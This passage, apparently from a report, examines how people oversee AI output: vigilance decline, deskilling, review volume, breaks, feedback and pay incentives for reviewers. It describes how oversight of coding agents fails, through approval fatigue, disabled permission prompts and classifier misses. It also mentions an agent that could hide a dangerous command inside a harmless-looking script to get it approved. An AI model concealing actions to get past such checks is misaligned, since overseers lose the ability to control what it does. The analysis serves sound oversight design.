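Judging first also benefits the employer, because it records what reviewers thought before the AI could influence them. If an AI's reliability fell from 90% to 60%, disagreements between its answers and the reviewers' first answers should rise across the team. The employer could see this even if hardly any reviewer had noticed a change. The method suits grading and diagnosis, where reviewers can write down a definite answer. A code reviewer can't write the whole change first, but could list what it should do and which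 files it should touch before opening it.

### Losing the ability to check

More checking helps only if the reviewer can still recognise an error. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skill.

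The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

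The doctors may not have lost any skill. With an average of 28 years' experience, they seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months, but their habits could have changed that fast. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when they had AI assistance, and suggest that doctors may wait for the AI's marks when they should be searching. In another reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors shift their attention to parts of the job that the AI doesn't do. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the ability to work without the AI.

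The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which can affect how much they find, and did not fully explain how patients came to be in the later group. The later group is known to have included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this makes the decline harder to dismiss.

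Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that their paper has since received a correction. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* draws the opposite lesson from a study by Okumura and colleagues. An employer should treat skill loss among experienced reviewers as plausible but unproven.

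Some more direct evidence comes from people who are still learning. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average. These programmers also ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided, which are the skills a code reviewer needs.

Skill loss and complacency can also reinforce each other. If a reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, the value of each check halves. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a missed error then has to cost $750 instead of $375 before checking is worthwhile. The reviewer therefore has more reason to skip checks, and gets even less practice.

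### How much practice keeps a skill alive

Singh and colleagues model the minimum share of work in which people must stay involved to keep their skill. Involvement can mean doing the work by hand or reviewing it in depth. Let h be that share and π the probability that the AI fails. In the model, people who are less capable than the AI lose skill when the AI works without them, at a rate proportional to γ(1 − h)(1 − π). They gain skill by staying involved, at a rate proportional to φhπ(1 − π). Here γ and φ measure how fast people forget and learn. Skill holds steady when the loss equals the gain, which happens at

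h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, π falls and the required share rises. Bauer uses the same formula to calculate a minimum of 75% for software development, assuming the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, assuming it fails 10% of the time. If the example team's reviewers forget and learn equally fast, and each wrong output counts as a failure, they would have to stay involved in 99% of items at an error rate of 1 in 100, and in 99.9% at 1 in 1,000.

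These extreme figures come from assuming that people learn very little from involvement if the AI almost never fails. Singh and colleagues also give a general formula that allows other assumptions. If reviewers learn from working through the AI's correct outputs, and again forget and learn equally fast, the minimum is 50% however rare failures become. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability. Because these answers range from 20% to 99.9%, an employer can't take a quota from theory and would do better to measure what reviewers can still do.

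Regulators of some other jobs require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the American rules. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test, which matters because working the required hours doesn't guarantee that they have kept their skills.

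For AI review, the equivalent is to test people on unfamiliar cases without their usual automated checker, because good results with the checker can hide a loss of skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raised detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker worked. But the organisation then stopped paying for routine practice, and when the checker first failed, its staff caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. The organisation had anticipated the loss of skill and judged that practice cost more than it was worth, so the loss was not due to complacency.

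A test with 100 wrong items and 100 correct ones would reveal a large loss of skill between tests but probably not a small one. An employer also needs some margin above the minimum skill, because retraining takes time. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the minimum until then, the team has to start with 37% more skill than the minimum.

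## Setting the volume of review, the shifts, the breaks and the feedback

The volume of review is the simplest thing for an employer to change. In its post introducing Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it blamed approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many harmless ones. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

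A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since even a careful reviewer on the example team approves about 99% of items when the AI is wrong on 1 in 100. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for approval, which is more informative. They probably read plans more closely than single commands, though a user can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one.

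Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the check off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts disabled altogether. An employer who adds approval steps for safety could therefore end up with less checking.

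Anthropic's remedy was to ask people less often. Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without approval, because those actions change nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier. Auto mode also sets aside any user-written rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

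Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier also misses some dangerous commands.

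Having the paid testers from Anthropic's experiment review the commands that the classifier allowed would hardly have helped. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands among these, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. But the testers had also clicked through all the routine prompts, and a person who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

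### When more review lowers safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who can check only so many items before tiring. If C is that capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action at item number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th item, 80% at the 35th and 60% at the 45th. From the 65th item on, the rate stays at 20%.

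Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and an AI model scored the risk of each action, and actions that scored above a cut-off went to the simulated reviewer. A high cut-off let dangerous actions run without review, while a low one fatigued the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
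|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These percentages can't be used to predict how a real team would perform. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the scoring was poor at identifying them.

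This reasoning applies more widely, because each extra item uses up attention that later items need. Suppose a reviewer is ten items past capacity and has 30 more to check, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. In Turan's model, adding an item before those 30 lowers the detection rate on them by about two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.006 fewer errors among them on average (30 × 0.01 × 0.02). If the reviewer would catch an error in the extra item 80% of the time, sending it reduces the total number of errors they can expect to catch unless it has at least a 0.75% chance of being wrong.

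*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and notes that this can happen unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through.

### Sorting items by stakes and reversibility

At four minutes an item, the example team needs 1,333 hours a month to check all 20,000 items carefully. Ten people working eight hours a day for 20 days supply 1,600 hours. That leaves each reviewer 80 minutes a day for breaks, meetings and writing up errors.

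One way to reduce the load is to reserve people's time for the items where an error would do the most damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a response to a US government consultation in which Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person simply confirm some actions. For others, it hands over control so the person can change the details or add missing context before the agent continues.

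Stakes and reversibility need to be considered separately. A wrong price on a shop's website can be expensive but takes a minute to correct. A clumsy email to a colleague does little harm but can't be unsent. Deleting customer records that have no backup is harmful and permanent.

The next table shows one way for the example team to divide its work, assuming that the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100 in every group, and that a 12-minute check catches 90% of errors and a 4-minute check catches 80%.

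| Type of item | Items a month | Share checked | Minutes per check | Hours | Errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes and easy to undo | 12,000 | 5%, at random | 4 | 40 | 120 | 115 |
| Either high stakes or hard to undo | 6,000 | All | 4 | 400 | 60 | 12 |
| Both high stakes and hard to undo | 2,000 | All | 12 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 20,000 | 43% | | 840 | 200 | 129 |

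The team may be better off even though it now misses 129 errors a month instead of 40. Suppose a missed error costs $50 in the top row, $1,000 in the middle row and $20,000 in the bottom row. The monthly damage then falls from about $93,000 to about $58,000, and the reviewers spend 493 fewer hours checking. The damage falls only because the team catches two more errors in the bottom row, so an employer should find out whether longer checks catch more errors before relying on this estimate.

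The random 5% sample is meant to show whether the AI is getting worse at work that nobody otherwise reads. Reviewers would normally find about five errors a month in that sample, and about 14 if the error rate tripled. Once the AI is wrong on only 1 item in 1,000, the sample will usually contain at most one error, and the team would need a much larger sample to notice a change.

The main danger in this arrangement is that an item put in the wrong group may not be checked at all. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. AI personas are a weak substitute for people, but an employer would still be wise to write down the sorting rules,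 with examples, and check whether different people apply them the same way.

The rules should also depend on what an action does, whatever its label. Anthropic's classifier judges commands by their effect so that an agent can't get a dangerous command approved by hiding it in a harmless-looking script. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. Users know what they meant, so doubt about authorisation is a good reason to ask them, even when software decides everything else.

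For work that is easy to undo, reviewers can also check changes in batches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. This interrupts reviewers less often and lets them see how the changes fit together, but the review comes too late for an action that can't be reversed.

### Shifts and breaks

A lighter load makes room for breaks. A half-hour rest restored detection in Mackworth's clock experiments, and much shorter pauses may also help. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which people watched a similar clock while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of their responses.

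The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray at airports review images without a break. They should normally review images continuously for no more than 20 minutes, then spend at least ten minutes not reviewing any. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the airport rules in February but left the limit unchanged.

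On this schedule, a member of the example team with 100 items a day would need 9 hours and 50 minutes for 400 minutes of checking and 19 ten-minute breaks. After sorting, the same person has about 43 items and 252 minutes of checking, and the day takes 6 hours and 12 minutes with breaks. Reviewers could also use the breaks for other work, since the airport rule prohibits looking at images but not other tasks.

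Cervical cancer screening has a stricter rule, with breaks every 10 to 15 minutes, but evidence from breast screening suggests such limits may be unnecessary for some work. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts in the English screening programme. The share of cancers the experts caught did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours.

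The experts also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th woman. After a break the recall rate partly returned to its earlier level, so frequent breaks would have meant more unnecessary tests. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in part of the study they worked through the cases in opposite orders. The recall rate fell for both, so easier cases coming later did not cause the fall.

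In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, however, the number of cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, and that this reduced detections more in Norway because of where the radiologists there had set their threshold. They also mention a trial in which airport screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, and could choose to take a break, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20.

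The mammogram readers were highly trained, set their own pace and could stop when they liked. A code reviewer with a queue may have similar freedom, but someone approving a live stream of agent actions does not. A fixed limit like the airport one therefore makes most sense when reviewers can't control the pace. Reviewers with a queue can probably choose their own breaks if their workload is realistic, but a quota of 100 items a day at four minutes each would leave them little choice.

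*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and dividing long-running or high-stakes work among several people. Unassisted work would give reviewers the practice they need to keep their skills. But a reviewer who takes over halfway through a long agent run has to learn what the agent has already done, so handovers should come at natural stopping points.

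### What feedback does in the laboratory

Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline in detection. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested this with 595 students at two American universities. A character flashed on a screen about once a second, and the students had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The nine-minute task had five blocks, each with 15 zeros among 90 characters.

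All the students had a ten-second pause between blocks. About half saw their accuracy for the block (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate), and the others saw only a countdown. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback, but by only 0.03 with it.

For a reviewer on the example team who starts out catching 80% of errors with a d′ of 3.49, four drops of 0.17 would reduce the detection rate to about 69%. Four drops of 0.03 would reduce it to about 78%. (Both figures assume that the criterion, c, stays the same.)

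Some of the benefit came from a jump in performance after the first score. When the researchers left out the first block, feedback still slowed the decline, but the effect was less than half as large. The students in the feedback group also received scores and rankings on other tasks during the same session, which may have made them more competitive.

In a second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes without those earlier rankings. Sensitivity fell by about 0.12 per block without feedback and 0.06 with it. A third experiment used almost the same task with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, which is much more selective, and feedback made no difference.

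The Notre Dame students performed better from the start and scored higher on reasoning tests. When Robison and colleagues combined data from the first and third experiments, feedback helped the students with the lowest reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the laboratory had also changed, so the explanation needs a separate test. If it is right, an employer with highly able reviewers may gain little from showing them their review scores.

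Most of the earlier studies that Robison and colleagues reviewed found that feedback helped, but those by Colquhoun, Helton, Szalma, Waldfogle and their colleagues each included a case in which it did not. Scores unrelated to people's real performance sometimes helped too, so part of the benefit may come simply from getting a score. Employers shouldn't invent scores, but they could ask reviewers to rate their own performance. In a study by Warm and colleagues, this reduced the decline.

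Feedback during training may improve performance even after the feedback stops. Teo and colleagues trained soldiers to spot improvised explosive devices, and those who received feedback did better on a later test that gave none. Their performance still declined during the test, so the training did not remove the need for breaks.

An employer copying these experiments has to know the right answers. Robison's students encountered 15 targets in about a minute and a half. A reviewer on the example team takes 15 working days to encounter 15 errors if the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, and 150 working days if it is wrong on 1 in 1,000. Before calculating a score, someone also has to find the errors the reviewer missed. The employer can get known answers much faster by planting errors.

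### What reviewers wanted over three months

Reviewers also want to know whether their work changes anything. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five a week as part of their normal job.

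The tutors generally found the amount of work manageable, but it was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect on the assistant. One described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The study suggests that cutting the volume won't be enough if reviewers think the work is pointless. It doesn't show that volume is unimportant, because five conversations a week is far fewer than the example team's 100 items a day.

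In week nine the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors could now filter conversations, share interesting ones with colleagues and receive responses to their comments. They particularly valued choosing what to review and sharing cases with one another. Between the workshops in weeks six and twelve, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery, but the tutors still wanted more frequent responses and more visible changes to the assistant.

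An employer could let reviewers choose some of the items they check, but probably not all of them. A reviewer who picks only interesting items will leave the dull ones unread, and the error counts will no longer represent the AI's work as a whole. One compromise is to assign a random share of the items and let reviewers choose the rest.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle this, because someone has to decide on the standard and take responsibility for it. An employer needs to do so before scoring reviewers, or a low score may only mean that a reviewer interpreted vague instructions differently.

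The study had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks. It did not measure how many bad answers the tutors caught, so it is better evidence about what makes review work bearable than about what makes it accurate. Still, an employer can act on it cheaply by telling reviewers what happened to each error they reported, and whether anyone changed the AI as a result.

### Signs that reviewers have stopped checking

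Employers can check review logs for signs of trouble before a serious error gets through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. If a reviewer on the example team goes from four minutes an item to two and still approves the same share, they may have started skimming.

Reviewers who speed up may have become more efficient. The mammogram readers' average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman, and they caught just as many cancers. Faster review is therefore a reason to test a reviewer's detection rate, but it doesn't show that the rate has fallen.

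Review time that doesn't vary with difficulty is harder to explain innocently, because even a fast expert should usually spend longer on a 400-line code change than on a ten-line one. An employer could compare each reviewer's typical time on the simplest quarter of their items with their typical time on the most complex quarter, measuring complexity by something the reviewer doesn't control, such as the number of files changed. Another warning sign is that a reviewer no longer opens extra files or asks for more evidence when the stakes are high.

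The third pattern is that reviewers disagree with the AI less and less over several weeks. When the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, a careful reviewer on the example team flags about 24 items a month, of which 16 are real errors and eight are false alarms. A drop to 12 in one month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. When the AI is wrong on only 1 item in 1,000, the reviewer flags about ten items a month, and a drop to five would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so an employer would need to combine counts from several months or several reviewers.

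Reviewers also disagree less when the AI improves. An employer can tell the difference by having a well-rested colleague check a random sample of items that the reviewer approved. If the AI has improved, the colleague should find fewer errors than in a similar earlier sample. Reviewers may also change how they intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. An employer who counted only rejected prompts would miss those interruptions.

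*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. It is therefore better to respond to a warning sign with a break, a change of task or a test of the reviewer's detection rate than with a reprimand, which would give reviewers more reason to hide their fatigue.

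## What it costs to pay for attention when the AI is rarely wrong

An employer who can't watch reviewers work might try paying them for being right. The simplest version is accuracy-based pay, which depends only on whether a reviewer's final answers are correct. For the example team, this is extremely expensive, and the cost rises as the AI improves.

### The price of a correct answer

Suppose the employer pays a bonus R for every item that is correct after review. A reviewer who approves an item unread still collects R whenever the AI was right. Checking changes the result only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices, so a check is worth its $3 of effort only if

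R × error rate × 0.8 ≥ $3

R has to be at least $375 when the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, and at least $3,750 when it is wrong on 1 in 1,000. The employer owes R on almost every item, because almost every item is correct.

| Per reviewer, per month | AI wrong on 1 in 100 | AI wrong on 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each correct item | $375 | $3,750 |
| A careful reviewer earns | $748,500 | $7,498,500 |
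| A clicker earns | $742,500 | $7,492,500 |
| Difference | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The $6,000 difference exactly compensates the reviewer for the effort of a month of careful checking. The rest of the money rewards reviewers for the AI's accuracy. Verifying only a random tenth of the items doesn't lower the expected bonus payments, because the bonus on each verified item then has to be ten times as large.

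When the AI makes 1 error in 100, the bonus needed to get people to check carefully costs about $47,000 for each error caught, although the effort behind each catch is worth only $375. If a missed error does $10,000 of damage, careful checking is worthwhile, but an employer who could get it only with this bonus would do better to go without. At 1 error in 1,000, each catch costs about $4.7 million. No employer would pay such bonuses, so in practice the checking doesn't happen.

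### The contracting paradox

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a Wharton summary, employers may rationally put off adopting a better AI, or run it without oversight, even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results. Employers who ignore the problem either overpay for supervision or lose it without noticing.

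The excess cost arises because the employer can't take back what it pays when careless work happens to succeed. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) analyses a worker whose careful work always succeeds and whose careless work succeeds with probability q. If pay can't fall below zero, the reward for success has to be at least the extra cost of care divided by (1 − q). If care costs an extra $3, a careful check catches every error and the AI is right 99% of the time, the minimum reward is $3 ÷ 0.01, or $300, which is $297 more than the cost of care. In the paper's model, a firm may respond by redesigning the job to need less care and pay less, even when careful work would create more value. Sometimes the firm and the worker both end up worse off.

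Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved more general results. Let p be the AI's error rate and C a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, and reviewers don't mind risk, then

expected pay per item ≥ C ÷ p

More complicated rules can involve thresholds, random spot checks or bonuses for agreeing with colleagues. For any rule based only on correct answers, in which another correct answer never reduces pay, the bound is

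expected pay per item ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

Here μ converts money into the satisfaction a reviewer gets from it, and μ⁻¹ converts that satisfaction back into money. This bound rises much more slowly than the first. For reviewers who don't mind risk, going from 1 error in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the first bound by ten and the second by only 1.5. But both grow without limit as errors become rarer, which Yin and colleagues call incentive collapse.

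These results depend on several assumptions, and an employer may be able to escape by breaking one:

- **Pay is never negative.** If it could be, the employer could fine reviewers for missed errors and would not need to pay so much for correct items.
- **The employer can't see effort.** Otherwise it could pay $3 for each check. Asking reviewers to record what they tested may therefore help, if the record is hard to fake.
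- **Reviewers care only about money and effort, and know the error rate.** A reviewer who takes pride in catching errors needs a smaller bonus. One who believes the error rate is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100 needs a bonus ten times as large.
- **All items look equally risky.** If reviewers could tell where the AI tends to fail, checking those items would pay off more often.
- **Pay depends only on final answers, and every error is the AI's own.** A bounty for each catch breaks the first half of this assumption. Planted errors, the solution Yin and colleagues propose, break the second.

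### A bonus for a perfect stretch

The proof of the second bound also assumes that a single pay rule must work at every error rate. An employer who changes the rule as the AI improves can pay much less, at least for a while.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000 and the employer pays a bonus for each month with no missed errors. A careful reviewer has a 67% chance of earning it, while one who approves everything without checking has a 14% chance. The bonus must be about $11,200 to make careful checking worthwhile for the reviewer, which costs the employer an average of about $7,500 a month for a careful reviewer. If the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, a bonus of about $1,120 for every 200 items without a missed error gives the same incentive at the same monthly cost.

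This works because the reviewer can expect the AI to make about two errors in each stretch, so a perfect result is real evidence of care. If the AI were wrong on only 1 item in 100,000, a reviewer who clicked through without checking would have a perfect month 98% of the time, and the monthly cost would rise to about $378,000. To keep the cost at $7,500, the employer would have to judge each reviewer over 200,000 items, which takes more than eight years.

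Even at the higher error rates, a careful reviewer loses the bonus a third of the time through bad luck. A reviewer who learns of a miss early in the month has no reason to check anything else that month. Someone also has to verify every item in the period, which is much of the work the employer wanted the reviewer to do.

### Paying for each catch

With a bounty for each confirmed catch, the employer pays only when a reviewer finds a real error. The bounty has to be the same $375 at the higher error rate or $3,750 at the lower one. A careful reviewer catches an average of 16 errors a month at the higher rate and 1.6 at the lower one, and so earns an average of $6,000 a month either way. That is $3 an item, which exactly covers the cost of the effort. A reviewer who clicks through without checking earns nothing.

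A reviewer's income becomes much less predictable as errors become rarer. Monthly bounties average $6,000, and they typically vary from that by about $1,500 at 1 error in 100 and by about $4,700 at 1 in 1,000. At the lower error rate, a careful reviewer earns no bounty in a fifth of months and at least $11,250 in another fifth. Reviewers who dislike risk will want extra pay or will take a different job.

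Bounties also encourage false alarms. Without a penalty for them, a reviewer could flag all 2,000 items unread, collect the bounty on every error and earn $7,500, more than the careful reviewer gets. A charge of $4 for each false alarm makes that unprofitable at either error rate. But with a $375 bounty, a reviewer would still gain on average by flagging any item with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. If confirming a flag takes a senior colleague an hour, the employer will want fewer flags. A $20 charge would raise the cut-off to about 5%.

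Unfounded reports became a burden for the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, who had paid outsiders for finding security flaws since 2019. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about a fifth of all submissions were low-quality AI output, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The project ended its bounty in January 2026, explaining that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

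Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May, after the project had stopped paying for reports, they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and their quality was "way higher than ever before". Ending the bounty may have discouraged bad reports, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from each. An employer has more control than curl did, because it knows who its reviewers are and can track their false alarms. Still, curl's experience suggests that requiring a written explanation with each flag won't deter false alarms if an AI can write a plausible explanation in seconds.

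A bounty gives the employer no information about the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose it pays $375 a catch and the AI then improves from 1 error in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A check now earns the reviewer an average of 30 cents for $3 of effort, so a self-interested reviewer who notices the improvement stops checking. Catches fall to zero, and the employer could easily conclude that the AI has improved further. To set the right bounty, the employer needs an estimate of the error rate that doesn't come from the reviewers.

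A flat bounty also pays as much for a trivial mistake as for a security hole. Reviewers will then look for whatever errors are easiest to find, so the employer should scale the bounty to the damage an error could do.

### Fines, deferred pay and dismissal

Fines can make accuracy-based pay affordable. Suppose the employer pays $3.75 per item and fines the reviewer for each missed error. The fine is $375 if the AI is wrong on 1 item in 100, or $3,750 if it is wrong on 1 in 1,000. At either error rate, a careful reviewer averages $6,000 a month, while one who clicks through without checking averages nothing.

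However, the employer has to be able to collect the fines. If the AI makes 1 error in 1,000, a clicker misses three or more errors in about a third of months and owes the employer money in those months. If the employer can cut this pay to zero but no further, the clicker's average pay rises to about $2,000. The careful reviewer's stays close to $6,000, so the difference is only about $4,000, which no longer covers the $6,000 of effort.

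Deferred pay partly solves this. An employer can hold back part of a checker's pay for several months and release it if no missed errors have surfaced. This leaves more money to deduct from and more time for errors to surface. But if only one missed error in ten surfaces, the deduction has to be ten times as large, or $37,500 at the lower error rate.

Fines and deferred pay also discourage reviewers from reporting their own misses. A reviewer who realises on Thursday that they approved a dangerous change on Monday would lose thousands of dollars by reporting it. If the employer can still undo the change, that report may be worth more than any check the fine encouraged. Employers could waive the penalty for reviewers who report their misses promptly.

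Dismissal puts a reviewer's future pay at stake. If every missed error surfaced and led to dismissal, and the AI were wrong on 1 item in 1,000, the job would have to be worth $3,750 more to the reviewer than the next best alternative to keep them attentive. An extra $1,500 a month, beyond compensation for the effort, would be enough. But even a careful reviewer misses an error about every ten weeks when the AI is wrong on 1 item in 1,000, and about every week when it is wrong on 1 in 100, so the employer would constantly be dismissing good reviewers.

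Dismissing people for clear evidence of skipped checks makes more sense than dismissing them for missing a single error. Even that threat means little to a contractor who expects the work to end in a month.

### Paying for volume

Rewarding what is easy to count, such as items reviewed per hour, can be worse than offering no incentive, though many employers will be tempted to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When a person has several duties, paying more for one draws attention away from the others. If volume is easy to measure and quality is not, paying per item can increase volume at the expense of quality.

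Suppose the example team's employer pays $2 an item and there is always another item waiting. A careful check takes four minutes. A clicker who spends ten seconds on each item could approve 24 in that time, so the careful reviewer gives up $46 in item payments as well as $3 in effort. To make checking worthwhile at 1 error in 100, the bounty for a catch has to rise from $375 to about $6,100 to offset the incentive to hurry that per-item pay creates.

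Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some parts of the work are easy to measure. More generally, the harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for duties that compete with it. A fixed wage doesn't reward care, so it relies on reviewers being willing to do some careful work anyway. It does remove the reward for haste, but an hourly quota can restore it even if pay is fixed.

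They also recommend separating jobs by how easily an employer can measure them. One reviewer could handle routine items whose results are quick to verify, with a bonus for good work. Another could investigate difficult changes on a fixed salary, with no target for the number completed. If one person did both, the bonus would draw them towards the routine items.

### Changing the AI or dropping the check

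An employer can also make checking easier or ask for less of it. All the bonuses and bounties above are proportional to the cost of the effort a check takes, so a tool that cut that cost from $3 to $1.50 would halve them. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster and easier, including with AI tools that help people audit other AI output.

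The next table compares some larger changes for the whole team, assuming that reviewers check carefully and that 90% of the better AI's errors fall within a recognisable 5% of its items.

| Per month | Items checked | Cost of effort | Errors made | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI (wrong on 1 in 100), everything checked | 20,000 | $60,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Better AI (wrong on 1 in 1,000), everything checked | 20,000 | $60,000 | 20 | 4 |
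| Better AI, only its weak spots checked | 1,000 | $3,000 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Better AI, nothing checked | 0 | $0 | 20 | 20 |

A less reliable AI keeps reviewers busier, and in some economic models this makes it the better choice for the employer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employee who works less as the AI gets better. In one version, the employee wants the same outcome as the employer and would always find the best option if working alone. Adding an AI that finds it half the time and has the final say leaves the employer 25% worse off. In the model, the employer is better off with a more reliable AI when the employee's effort depends only weakly on the AI's quality, or when the employee's interests are very different from the employer's.

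The evidence on how much AI help reduces people's effort is mixed. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. But *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that showing an AI's assessments to people checking facts online reduced their effort by only about 10%, and that the value of the information outweighed this loss.

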